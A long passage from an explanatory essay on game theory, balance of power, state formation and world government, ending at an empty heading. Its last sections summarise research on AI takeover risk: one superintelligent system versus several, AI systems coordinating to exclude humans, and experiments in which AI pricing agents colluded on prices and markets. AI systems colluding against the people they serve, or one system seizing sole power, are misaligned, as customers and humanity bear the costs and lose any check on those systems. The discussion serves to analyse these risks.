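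Economists and computer scientists use the price of anarchy to measure the harm to the participants themselves. It is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost that a central planner could achieve. A ratio of 1 means that the participants as a group do no worse at equilibrium than they would under a planner who makes no mistakes.

The classic example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou. Many drivers travel from one town to another and can take either of two roads. The long road always takes an hour. The short road takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers who use it. The short road never takes longer than an hour, so everyone uses it, x becomes 1, and everybody takes an hour. A planner would choose x to minimise the average time

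x × x + (1 − x) × 1

which is lowest when x is ½. Half the drivers then take an hour and half take 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes. The price of anarchy is 1 ÷ ¾ = 4/3. Those sent down the long road would be no worse off than before, but each of them could save almost half an hour by switching to the short one.

A third more travel time is a modest loss. In 2002 the computer scientists Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that no road network does worse than this if each driver is a negligible part of the traffic and delays rise linearly with traffic. The loss grows if congestion builds up suddenly. For example, if the short road takes xᵖ hours for a large p, it stays fast until it is nearly full.

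| p | Planner's average time (minutes) | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 37 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 28 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 17 | 3.51 |
| 100 | 3 | 18.3 |

When p is 100, sending about 5% of drivers down the long road would let the rest arrive almost immediately. But nobody volunteers to take it, so everyone's trip takes an hour. As p increases, the ratio of this travel time to the lowest possible average grows without limit.

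Losses are small when an agent that moves towards the good outcome by itself already gets much of the benefit. Roughgarden made this precise. Let C be the total cost in equilibrium and C* the planner's total. Suppose each agent in turn switched alone to the choice the planner would give it, and the costs the agents would then face added up to at most λC* + μC, where μ is less than 1. In equilibrium nobody gains by switching alone, so C cannot exceed this sum, and therefore

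C/C* ≤ λ/(1 − μ)

For traffic games where delays increase linearly with traffic and each driver noticeably affects the delays, as a few large haulage companies might, Piliouras and colleagues give λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, which limits the ratio to 5/2. The same limit applies to the average delays of agents whose regret falls to zero, even if their behaviour never settles.

No such limit exists when an agent that acts alone gets almost none of the benefit. In Alexander's example, a thousand fish farmers each earn nothing in equilibrium instead of $700, because a farmer who installs a filter alone pays its whole cost and gets a thousandth of the benefit. In the guns-and-butter model with decisiveness 1, N agents produce 1/N of what they could without arms, so the share lost grows with every agent that joins.

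The ratio can mislead in other ways. If every journey in Pigou's example also included an hour on a shared bridge, drivers would choose exactly as before, but the ratio would fall from 1.33 to 1.14. Piliouras and colleagues also show that the worst equilibria behind some well-known limits are unstable, so agents who learn would move away from them. But learning can also make matters worse. Take two identical roads that each take xᵖ hours. In equilibrium half the drivers use each road, which is also what a planner would choose, so the price of anarchy is 1. If all the drivers react to yesterday's traffic by switching to the road that was empty, they crowd together every day and take 2ᵖ times as long, which is 16 times as long when p = 4. Piliouras and colleagues prove that learners who respond strongly to delays can fall into such oscillations.

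Repetition can also improve or worsen outcomes. Pigou's drivers could take turns on the long road and average 45 minutes each, if they had a way to deal with those who skipped their turn. In the thermostat game, a single round would give the best possible outcome, but repetition makes 99 degrees possible.

### When agents can talk and change the rules

The folk theorem does not allow for people in a room at 99 degrees talking to each other. In their proof, Fudenberg and Maskin assume that everyone ignores it when several players depart from the plan at once. If groups can depart together, far fewer outcomes are stable. A plan would fail if some other plan were better for everybody, because all the agents could agree to switch.

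Agreements sometimes end harmful customs in this way. In 1996 the political scientist Gerry Mackie described how Chinese families gave up binding their daughters' feet. A family that stopped by itself risked leaving its daughter unmarried. Reformers founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Once enough families had joined, daughters with unbound feet could find husbands, and the custom largely disappeared within a generation.

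Talking is harder when the rules punish it. Alexander imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and where citizens unite to kill anyone who disobeys, speaks against the rules or fails to enforce them. Nearly everyone may want to stop, but nobody can safely be the first to suggest it. Real dictatorships restrict meetings and newspapers for similar reasons. Even where people can talk freely, a large group may struggle to agree on a better outcome, because different outcomes favour different members.

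The ability to renegotiate can also weaken good arrangements. Suppose one miner raids the other, and both are about to begin years of mutual raiding as punishment. Both would rather go back to cooperating. If they always do, raiding goes unpunished and neither has a reason to keep cooperating. They can avoid this by choosing a punishment that the victim does not want to cancel. For one night the offender leaves the victim's claim alone while the victim raids, and then both cooperate again. The victim gets 5 that night instead of 3, so has no reason to forgive early. This deters raiding under the same condition as tit for tat, a discount factor of at least ⅔.

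Agents might change the game by making their plans visible. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied players who submit programs that can read one another's code before they act. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can sustain cooperation even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. But this setting also has a folk theorem, and programs can commit to extortion as well as to cooperation.

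Negotiation also serves only those who take part in it. Two miners who talk are more likely to stop robbing each other, but they may also agree on a cheaper way to dump their waste. The villagers downstream benefit if the miners care about them, or if the villagers acquire something the miners need.

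## Do independent powers survive? Evidence from simulated states and from history

Since the 1970s, political scientists have simulated states on computers because they cannot rerun history to see whether several powers would survive again. Each simulated state follows a few simple rules over hundreds of turns. These agent-based simulations show what the rules lead to, but not whether real states follow them.

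### Worlds that end in one empire

Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka published one of the first such simulations in 1977. Each hexagon on their map began as a separate state. States compared their strength with that of their neighbours, looked for allies and attacked when they expected to win, and the winners took territory. Balance-of-power theorists describe states as behaving in roughly this way, yet in many runs the states absorbed one another until only one empire was left. Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll extended the model in *Exploring Realpolitik* (1990), varying how much wars cost, how well states judged each other's strength and which rules they followed. Their runs also often ended in a single empire, but not always. In later work with the model, they found that a system of several states was more likely to last if some of them came to the aid of any victim of aggression.

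Waltz expected competition both to make states behave alike and to produce a balance of power. Simulations in *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (Cederman, 1997) show that competition fierce enough to make states behave alike can also leave a single dominant power instead of a balance.

A more recent simulation shows how this can happen without anyone planning it. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) placed 50 states on a grid of 900 provinces. In each turn, a state collects one unit of resources from every province it holds. It then attacks the neighbour it has the best chance of beating, if it estimates that chance to be better than even. A state fighting several wars divides its resources among them. The winner of a war takes one province from the loser, and if a state loses its capital, its other provinces become independent. Each run ended after 50 turns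 without fighting or when only one state remained.

Most runs ended with one state, even when Johnson and colleagues started with 10 or 100 states, changed the size of the grid, removed its edges, or made the outcome of wars depend more or less strongly on resources.

The states that survived usually overestimated their own strength, by a factor of about four in one typical run. Overconfident states fight and lose more wars, so many are destroyed. But a few win several wars in a row, using resources from the provinces they gain to fight the next war. Overconfident states also tend to attack the same weak neighbour at the same time, acting like allies without any agreement and forcing the victim to split its defences. Defenders get no such help because the rules give states no way to promise each other support. This makes the simulation a poor test of balance-of-power theory, though it illustrates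 well what happens if balancing fails.

Overconfidence became less of an advantage when fighting destroyed resources on both sides, and it stopped being one when the losses were high enough. But requiring better odds before an attack made the world more warlike, because it held back states that judged their strength correctly, and those that overestimated it did even better.

Simulations of conquest also tend towards one empire for a purely mathematical reason. Suppose two states hold ten provinces each, and the winner of each war takes one province from the loser. When the states are the same size, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows how long it takes on average for one state to gain all twenty provinces, depending on the larger state's chance of winning a war when their sizes differ.

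| Larger state's chance of winning each war | Average number of wars until one state is left |
|---|---|
| 60% | 38 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 40% | 630 |

Even if the smaller state usually wins, an unlucky series of defeats will eventually destroy one of the two. A strong defence greatly delays this but doesn't prevent it. Several states can survive indefinitely only if the wars stop, if states that lose wars are not destroyed, or if new states appear as fast as old ones vanish.

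### When no state can be conquered

*A Model for the Emergence of New Political Actors* (Axelrod, 1995) simulates ten actors that can demand payment from each other but cannot conquer each other. They stand in a circle, and each starts with wealth between 300 and 500. Three times a year, a randomly chosen actor may demand up to 250 from a neighbour, which can pay or fight. In a fight, each side destroys an amount of the other's wealth equal to a quarter of its own, so if one has 400 and the other 300, the stronger loses 75 and the weaker 100. Every actor gains 20 at the end of the year.

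Early demands often lead to fights, because fighting costs less than paying the full tribute as long as the attacker's wealth is under 1,000. Two actors' commitment to each other grows in steps of 10 percentage points when one pays the other or when they fight on the same side, and it shrinks when they fight on opposite sides. An actor with a 30% commitment to one side in a war contributes 30% of its wealth to that side. An actor can attack someone beyond its immediate neighbours only if every actor in between joins it.

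The number of actors never changes, so the model tests whether one comes to dominate the rest. In five runs of 1,000 years, 14 of the 50 actors ended with wealth above 10,000, or about three per run. Half of these had started with below-average wealth, since rich actors attracted demands from other strong ones. The successful actors usually had a group of neighbours that paid them tribute and fought alongside them. Members of a group sometimes fought one another, but none ever fought its strongest member. This resembles Papazyan's prediction that a few agents end up with most of the power, though the actors here can also form alliances.

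The groups did not always bring lasting peace. One population had no fights after year 200, but another had a series of wars around year 900 that destroyed over three-quarters of the world's wealth. The richest actor joined the first war to help a weak ally, using only a tenth of its forces. Each war increased its commitment, so it lost more in the next. In runs of 10,000 years, strong actors continued to rise and fall.

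Axelrod then let every actor reach every other, as if they all had navies, and one powerful actor tended to dominate. This result supports Mearsheimer's view that distance and oceans help keep great powers independent, though the evidence is only five main runs and a brief set of variations.

### Empires that break apart

*Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies* models villages that conquer one another to form chiefdoms, states and empires, but it also lets subordinate chiefs secede. Large polities keep forming and collapsing over decades to centuries. They last longer if decisiveness is high, meaning that the wealthier side nearly always wins, and if people accept a rule for choosing the next ruler. High decisiveness therefore helps a leader keep its conquests as well as defeat its rivals.

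Luck and technology influence which empires arise. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World* (Bennett, 2022) simulated large farming states and nomadic confederations across Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. The simulation matched the historical record only when its general rules about expansion and collapse were supplemented with specific advances in warfare and farming in particular regions.

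States may also accept a leader without being conquered. In *Hierarchy and war*, van Beek, Lopate and colleagues (2025) simulated states that bargain over disputed issues and fight if bargaining fails. A state can join a bloc led by a major power, which makes war more damaging for its opponents and gives it better information about them. In return it gives the leader tribute, such as military bases or changes in policy, and gives more if its form of government differs from the leader's. It can leave the bloc when membership is no longer worth the tribute.

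In this model, the danger of war leads states to join blocs, and they do some balancing against other blocs, although no state intends to preserve a balance. Blocs tend to form after major wars and lose support as memories of those wars fade. Most fighting is between members of different blocs, but van Beek and colleagues find that this is partly because states with the most to quarrel about join different blocs. Breaking up the blocs would therefore not necessarily make the states more peaceful.

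The number of states in a model can also change its conclusions. *Trilateral politics in hierarchy war and state formation* compares two-state and three-state simulations and finds that two-state models overestimate the likelihood of war and underestimate how often states will unite by agreement. Even so, states in the simulations were at least 2.5 times as likely to unite because of war as for economic gain. A third state can also act as a buffer and prevent some wars between its neighbours.

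### How often one power has dominated

Most of the evidence for balance-of-power theory comes from modern Europe, where no state has managed to conquer all the others. To test the theory more widely, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth collected eight studies of state systems from other places and periods in *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007). They count one state as a hegemon over another if it effectively controls the other's foreign policy. They classify a whole system as hierarchic if one state dominates most of it militarily and politically, and as balanced if it has two or more leading powers. This table summarizes what happened in the systems they chose.

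| System | Outcome | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, 900–600 BCE | Assyria dominated most of the region | Babylonians and Medes destroyed it |
| Greek cities and Persia, 5th century BCE | A Greek alliance defeated Persia's invasion | Macedon subdued most of the cities in 338 BCE |
| India, about 600–232 BCE | The Maurya empire ruled most of the subcontinent | It broke up within about fifty years |
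| China before 221 BCE | Qin conquered all its rivals | Qin soon fell, but the Han dynasty reunited China |
| Mediterranean after 200 BCE | Rome dominated the region | Its western empire collapsed in the fifth century CE |
| Aztec and Inca regions, 15th century | One empire dominated each region | Spain conquered both |
| East Asia, 1300–1900 | China was dominant, but Korea, Vietnam and Japan kept their own rulers | China lost its position in the nineteenth century |

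Kaufman and colleagues conclude that hegemony was the result "over and over again." This contradicts Waltz's claim that states have balanced against hegemony throughout history. There is also little support for the weaker claim that threatened states will try to balance, since many tried too late or too weakly, and others helped the rising power.

Balancing against one power can help another become a hegemon, as happened in Greece around 200 BCE. Rhodes, Pergamon and Athens feared Macedon and asked Rome for help. Rome defeated Macedon and within two generations controlled Greece. The three states had balanced against the closer threat and underestimated the more distant one. In China, Qin used bribes and separate deals to keep its rivals from uniting. Each rival could also hope that another would take on the burden of stopping Qin.

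These cases don't show that hegemony usually eliminates the other agents, because the coding rule counts a case as hegemony whether or not they survive. Qin destroyed its rivals, but Ming China only took tribute from Korea, which kept its own king, army and laws.

The choice of period matters as much. Chinese states competed for about 550 years before Qin defeated its last rival in 221 BCE. The system ended as an empire, but counting the decades before then would classify it as a long-lived plural system. Kaufman and colleagues also compare systems by decade, which gives long plural periods more weight than the final outcome. The choice of borders matters too. Rome looks like the only great power if the system is limited to the Mediterranean, but it had a strong rival if the system includes Parthia, which ruled Iran and Mesopotamia.

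Europe is an important exception. The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson studied its great powers since 1495 and found that they tended to form coalitions against the strongest land power, mainly when it was exceptionally strong. They expect this behaviour on a continent of neighbouring land powers, but not against a leading naval power such as Britain, which threatened other states' territory less. New great powers also entered the European system from its edges, notably Russia and later the United States. Each gave the weaker side a potential ally that a would-be conqueror had not yet defeated.

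The book deliberately leaves out modern Europe, so we cannot use its cases to estimate how common hegemony has been overall. The cases also overlap, since two chapters cover Rome and two cover the Greeks. They are enough to refute a universal tendency towards a balance of power, but there are far too few of them to establish that systems of states always tend towards empire.

### Bands that put down would-be rulers

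Humans lived in small foraging groups for most of their existence, and anthropologists have found that many such groups have no chief who can give orders. Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that some members of these groups would like to rule, but the others actively keep them down. He called this arrangement a "reverse dominance hierarchy" because the many dominate the few.

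Band members usually respond first with gossip and ridicule when someone tries to dominate them. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, the anthropologist Richard Lee reported, a hunter who has killed a large animal is expected to play it down, and the others complain about how thin it is. They do this to keep the hunter from becoming arrogant. If a member keeps giving orders, the others may stop listening or move away at night. In extreme cases they kill the bully, sometimes after asking the bully's relatives to agree or to do it.

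Weapons make the members of a band more equal, because even a weak person with a poisoned arrow can kill the strongest. Hobbes expected this kind of equality to lead to war. Boehm's cases suggest that it can prevent domination, provided that people can agree on who has gone too far. Agreement is easier in a band of thirty than among thousands of strangers. Bands also have little to seize, and a member who leaves can find food elsewhere.

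Boehm drew on dozens of ethnographic reports, but few of the anthropologists had seen an execution, so much of the evidence for the harshest punishments comes from stories people told them. In many of these societies, equality applied mainly to adult men and did less to protect women from their husbands.

*Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* describes how societies grew much larger by adding levels of authority above existing ones. A village head then answers to a district chief, who answers to a king. Villagers who are tired of the king cannot simply ignore him. To resist him, they need to coordinate with people in other villages, while he can deal with each village separately.

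### Grain, gold and coltan

Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali argue in *The Origin of the State* (2022) that this change depended less on the size of the surplus from farming than on how easily somebody could take it. An older explanation is that farming produced a surplus, which could support rulers. Farmers harvest wheat or rice at a known time and have to store it for the rest of the year, so a tax collector knows when to come and what to look for. Cassava can stay in the ground for many months and rots within days of harvest, so a collector would have to dig it up, carry the heavy roots away and eat them quickly.

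To test this, they compared hundreds of traditional societies and estimated how many calories their land could yield from cereals and from roots and tubers. Societies had more levels of political authority where the land favoured cereals. Productive land by itself made little difference. Existing rulers may have forced farmers to grow grain, so it helps that the comparison used potential yields rather than the crops people actually grew. Other differences between the regions could still explain the pattern.

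Two apparent exceptions fit the argument well, because both societies stored food that others could take. Foragers on the northwest coast of North America had nobles and slaves, and they dried and stored large quantities of salmon. The Incas built an empire partly on potatoes, which they freeze-dried in the mountain air and kept in state warehouses.

Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra found similar behaviour among armed groups in eastern Congo, where the government had lost control of much of the countryside. In *On the Origins of the State* (2020), he used village surveys to reconstruct when armed groups arrived, left and collected taxes. The region produces gold and coltan, an ore used in electronics. Coltan is bulky and hard to hide, but a miner can hide gold in a pocket.

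When the world price of coltan jumped in 2000, armed groups settled at the coltan mines, taxed the coltan leaving the mines and protected the mines from other groups. When gold became more valuable, groups had less to gain from taxing the mines, so they moved to the villages where miners spent their money. They set up administrations there, charged for permission to mine and taxed the villagers. Villagers were generally better off under a group that had settled, as the economist Mancur Olson's theory of settled rulers predicts.

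This is stronger evidence than a comparison between ancient societies, because world prices changed for reasons unrelated to conditions in these villages. But it comes from a place full of weapons, where some armed groups had foreign support and the national army was one of the tax collectors. It shows how armed people choose whom to rule. Where nobody has an advantage in weapons, farmers with a valuable crop might organise their own defence instead.

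### Reach, and the cases nobody recorded

Whether independent agents survive depends heavily on how far a strong one can reach. In Axelrod's simulation, several centres of power survived as long as actors could fight only through their neighbours. Looking at history, the political scientist Robert Gilpin argued that a state loses strength as it fights further from home, and that better transport and communications reduce this loss. Crops that stay in the ground and bands that can walk away are also out of a strong power's reach, though for different reasons. None of these protections is permanent, and the Incas lost theirs when Spanish ships crossed the oceans that had kept them safe.

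A conqueror must also keep the territory it takes. Johnson and colleagues ended a run as soon as one state controlled the map, so an empire that would have split ten turns later counted as final. All the ancient empires in the table eventually fell, but their collapses are a poor guide to how long an empire will last if it can stop its provinces from seceding and its generals from rebelling.

The historical record is also biased towards domination. Empires built monuments and kept tax records, while small independent groups often left little that archaeologists can find. A region that had several modest powers for a thousand years may appear in history books only when somebody conquered it. Grain farmers are also easier to study than people who lived on roots, because the root eaters' tools and food rotted away.

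The evidence for equality among foragers has the opposite bias. The bands that anthropologists visited in the twentieth century lived mostly in deserts, dense forests and the Arctic, on land that farmers and kings had not wanted. Bands in richer places had joined larger societies, died out or been driven off long before anyone could study how they dealt with bullies.

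## Does a single authority do better?

Empires have often replaced systems of rival states, but this doesn't show whether people were better off under them. A single authority could bring more peace, or raise output and keep most of the gain for itself. It could also make mistakes that nobody is left to correct. No single authority has ever governed the whole world, so the evidence comes from rulers who controlled one territory and from hegemons that led other states without governing them.

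### One large power that pays for common goods

Hegemonic stability theory holds that an international system works best when one state dominates it. The theory grew out of *The World in Depression* (1973), in which the economist Charles Kindleberger partly blamed the Great Depression on the lack of a leading power. In the 1930s Britain could no longer keep its markets open and lend to countries in crisis, and the United States was able to do so but unwilling.

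The theory depends on how the benefits of a common good are spread. Suppose that keeping the sea lanes safe costs 30 and benefits the world by 100, divided in proportion to trade. A state with 40% of world trade gains 40, so it will pay the whole cost itself if necessary. If ten states have 10% each, each gains only 10, and none will pay the whole cost alone.

A small group of states can also solve the problem. Three states with 20% each would gain 60 together and could pay 10 each, as long as each could see what the others contributed. The political scientist Duncan Snidal argued along these lines that a small group could replace a hegemon. Keohane added that institutions founded by a hegemon can outlast its dominance, because other states benefit from them too. The historical evidence is also thin, consisting mainly of two hegemons, Britain and the United States, and the gap between them,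 when war debts and the gold standard were also causing trouble. A state strong enough to patrol the seas alone can also decide whose ships may use them.

### A ruler with a stake in the harvest

Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) argues that people can be better off under a single ruler than under competing bandits, even if the ruler is selfish. In the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of China, the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed people heavily but also suppressed bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson reasons that "roving bandits" take everything because whatever they leave will go to the next gang. A "stationary bandit" who monopolises theft in one place will collect again next year, so he gains by leaving people a reason to produce and by keeping other thieves away.

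Suppose people under such a ruler produce 100 units if they pay no tax, and one unit less for each percentage point of tax.

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler's revenue | Left for subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 19 | 56 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 19 | 6 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ruler collects the most revenue at a 50% tax rate, because at higher rates people produce so much less that revenue falls. The subjects keep only 25, but under roving bandits they might not have planted at all. The ruler also receives half of any extra output, so the ruler will pay for public works that add at least twice their cost to output. The ruler would build a canal that costs 10 and adds 30 to output, but not one that costs 10 and adds 15, even though the country would gain from both.

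The ruler must also expect to stay in power. Suppose a mill is worth 100 to a ruler who seizes it, and yields 10 in tax now and in every later year if he leaves it alone. A ruler with a 5% chance of losing power each year can expect 200 in tax from leaving it alone. If the chance is 20%, the expected tax is only 50, and seizing the mill pays better. Olson thinks subjects therefore had good reason to wish their king a long life, and even to favour hereditary succession, although it rarely produced the most able king. But he found no long line of absolute rulers who had consistently respected their subjects' property and contracts.

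Olson's theory supports having a government, but he favours shared power over control by one person. The members of a ruling majority earn incomes as well as collecting taxes, so they lose more than an autocrat does when taxes discourage work. With the numbers above, a ruling group that earned a third of all income would choose a tax rate of 25%, and one that earned half or more would not tax the others for its own benefit. Narrow groups behave worse than majorities, because a lobby that represents 1% of the economy can gain from a measure that costs the country almost a hundred times what the lobby receives.

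### When a ruler is worse than none

Some rulers may maximise personal power rather than revenue, as Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) suggests Stalin and Mao may have done. A ruler with a lot to lose may also resist liberal reforms for fear that a richer and freer society would rebel.

Moselle and Polak (2001), in *A Model of a Predatory State*, show that output and welfare can both be lower even under a ruler who wants revenue than under anarchy or organised banditry. Public goods don't necessarily help, because the ruler chooses the ones that increase revenue. For example, a road might raise a village's output from 100 to 120 but let tax collectors take 60% of it instead of 40%. The villagers would then keep 48 instead of 60. Moselle and Polak find that a "corrupt" state, which makes deals with bandits, is especially bad. They also suggest that poverty may cause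 statelessness rather than the other way round, so the poverty of stateless regions is weak evidence for the benefits of a state.

Others will also fight for the ruler's income. If the ruler's position is worth 25 and five equal rivals compete for it with decisiveness 1, they spend 20 in total. Konrad and Skaperdas (2006) model this rivalry in a population of peasants and bandits in *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State*. In one version of anarchy in their model, half the people are bandits and each peasant spends half the day on guard, so output is a quarter of what it could be. Lords can provide protection with fewer resources, but they then hire warriors to fight other lords for the right to tax the peasants. The fighting uses up everything that the better protection saved, and output can fall below its level under anarchy.

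Peasants in this model would do best in self-governing villages. But each member of a village of k people receives only 1/k of the benefit of their contribution to the common defence, so villages have to stay small, and small villages next to large predators put too much into defence to last. Konrad and Skaperdas found no long-run equilibrium in which self-governing villages survive.

These results count against a set of competing predators at least as much as against a single ruler. A single ruler that could stop every challenger would avoid the waste of rivalry, but no competitor would deter it from raising taxes. Skaperdas doubts that this situation would arise, because a monopoly on rule attracts competition that destroys the monopoly's advantages.

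*Anarchy and Development*, a paper on the poorest countries, concludes that their citizens may do better without a government if nothing can restrain the one they would get. Leeson made the same claim about Somalia, and the same doubts apply here. The general point still holds, because a limited and well-run state may not be an option.

### Is a world with one great power peaceful?

When the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States became the only great power, and scholars began to call the world unipolar. Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that this arrangement would be durable and peaceful if the United States stayed involved abroad. He reasoned that no state could hope to win a contest with it for leadership, and that it could settle quarrels between others because everyone would know that the side it backed would win.

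Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, agrees that great powers cannot fight each other when only one exists, but expects other kinds of war. In a unipolar world, a small state threatened by the dominant state has no other great power to protect it. It cannot be sure what the dominant state intends, so it may build up its own weapons, and the dominant state may attack to prevent this. If the dominant state withdraws instead, weaker states may fight one another. Monteiro supports the argument with figures on wars between states.

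| Period | Great powers | Years great powers spent at war | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945 | Several | 143 of 791 | 18% |
| 1946–1989 | Two | 14 of 88 | 16% |
| 1990–2011 | One | 13 of 22 | 59% |

Each great power counts separately here, so a year with six great powers adds six to the total, which makes the periods hard to compare. If six great powers each spent 18% of their years at war, independently of one another, at least one would be at war in about 70% of all years. Their wars were not independent, since they often fought each other, but this adjustment removes much of the contrast. The last row also covers only one country over 22 years.

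In a review of the article, Wohlforth (2012) replied that Monteiro's measure amounted to counting the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. He considered the period after 1990 the most peaceful since the modern state system began, whether judged by the number of wars, the number of deaths or an individual's chance of dying in a war. Wars in Syria, Ethiopia and Ukraine have since killed hundreds of thousands of people. Wohlforth is more convincing about how much war there was, but that doesn't show that American dominance caused the peace, because nuclear weapons and trade could also explain it. He accepts that his earlier work had not explained relations between strong and weak states, and Monteiro's account of why a weak state might resist remains plausible.

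Neither of them was describing a singleton. Monteiro considers a unipolar world anarchic and says his theory would no longer apply if the leading state could control how all other states behaved abroad. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, he concludes that American dominance could last but would probably bring frequent conflict. A more complete monopoly of force might prevent those wars or turn them into rebellions.

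### Technologies that one mistake could make fatal

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives dangerous technology as a reason to want central control. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones have mixed effects, and a black one by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We have not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes partly to luck. Nuclear weapons, for example, need rare materials and large factories. If anyone could have made them at home, cities might not have survived the twentieth century.

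Bostrom says we live in a "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when each gains by refusing. In this condition, people's motives also vary so much that some would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, we will at some point acquire capabilities that make devastation extremely likely unless we leave this condition.

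An easily made bomb would require much better policing. If one person in a million were willing to use it, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide, and police who stopped 99% of them would miss 80. Policing by separate states might not be enough, because one failure could be fatal. If 200 states each had a 99% chance of preventing an attack, the chance that all would succeed would be only 13%. Other dangers would require control over states themselves, such as a weapon that let whoever struck first escape retaliation, or a profitable industry that slowly ruined the climate.

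Bostrom claims only that we cannot be confident the hypothesis is false. If the risk of disaster were a constant 0.1% each year, civilisation would have a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. But the risk need not be constant, since technology also produces vaccines, sensors and other defences. As a remedy, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device that constantly records them, but he acknowledges that a tyrant could also use such a system.

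### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Immanuel Kant, who wanted an end to war, still preferred separate states to a world monarchy. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that laws lose their force as a government extends its reach, and that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and finally collapse into anarchy. He proposed a voluntary federation of republics instead.

Kant expected a despotic world government to collapse, which would at least have ended the despotism. He expected this because distant provinces are hard to rule, but surveillance and automated police might remove that difficulty. A world government could then last and preserve its founders' errors. One formed in 1750 would probably have permitted slavery, and no rival navy could have acted against the slave ships.

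Weighing these dangers often means comparing a recurring risk with a one-time risk. Suppose that rivalry among states carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe every year, while founding a world authority carries a single 20% risk of permanent tyranny and no risk afterwards. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the world authority is safer only over periods longer than about 220 years, or about 22 years if the annual risk from rivalry is 1%. Nobody knows the real figures. One argument for waiting is that people living among rival states can still found a world authority later, provided that they get some warning before a catastrophe.

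Having several powers protects against some mistakes but makes others more likely. Columbus took his plan to sail west to Spain after Portugal rejected it, but China had no second court to resume the ocean voyages that the Ming court ended in the 1430s. Several powers are therefore less likely to miss an opportunity, but it is also more likely that one of them will go ahead with something that harms others. Columbus's voyages led to Spain's conquest of the Incas.

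A single authority does better when any one agent could take an action that cannot be reversed. If ten states could each release a dangerous technology, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one would release it is about 40%. A single authority with the same judgment would have a 5% chance of releasing it. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

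### One superintelligent system or several

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled the race between a leading AI system and a laggard, and tentatively conclude that humanity would be safer with several superintelligent systems than with one. They imagine that each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning its values match humanity's. If one system defeats all the others, it has a 10% chance of being aligned. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and these could defend human interests. People might also keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

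Whether this is right depends on how many aligned systems it takes to protect humanity. The table assumes that ten systems exist and that each one's alignment is independent of the others'.

| Aligned systems needed | Chance of having enough if each has a 10% chance of alignment | If each has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 26% | 99% |
| 3 | 7% | 95% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 62% |
| All 10 | Almost zero | 0.1% |

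A single system has a 10% chance of being aligned in one column and a 50% chance in the other. At 10%, ten systems are safer than one only if one or two aligned systems are enough. If any hostile system could do irreparable harm by itself, all ten would have to be aligned, and ten systems would be far more dangerous than one. Systems built by similar methods would also tend to share faults, so ten of them would be more like one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that long wars between AI systems could kill bystanders, and that a high enough risk of such wars could reverse their conclusion.

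Millidge (2026) stresses in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that a single dominant system would have to be perfectly aligned on the first attempt. A stable distribution of power among several systems might leave room to notice a fault and respond.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that alignment isn't enough. Developers usually train an AI system as if the world would not react to it. In one imagined example, rival reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings to guarantee their users a table. Each system does what its designers asked, but restaurants respond by overbooking, and tables sit empty in restaurants that are listed as full. More capable systems could make this worse, because people and other programs have more reason to respond to a system that exploits their habits effectively.

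One objection is that a single well-aligned system would be easier to oversee than many interacting ones. Trivedi and colleagues reply that it would still have to deal with people and institutions that adapt to it. It would also be a single point of failure, since nothing could compensate if its alignment were slightly wrong. This is a good answer for a powerful system that has to coexist with others, but it applies less well to a singleton, which could make its predictions more reliable by restricting people's freedom to adapt in ways that interfered with its plans.

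Several AI systems might also cooperate with each other and exclude humans. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that sufficiently advanced systems could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, so people could not stay safe by playing them off against each other. Humans might then be as vulnerable as the smallest of the four agents in the balance-of-power example, whose help the others did not need.

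Experiments have already produced some evidence of collusion on a small scale. Trivedi and colleagues cite some in which AI pricing agents charged more than the competitive price, and others in which AI agents divided up markets between them. Customers would pay for such an arrangement but have no part in it. But raising prices is much easier than agreeing on how to divide the world, and an aligned system would have a reason to break a deal that harmed people. Separate systems therefore protect humanity only if at least some of the systems with real power care about the people outside the deal.

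### Restraint without a ruler

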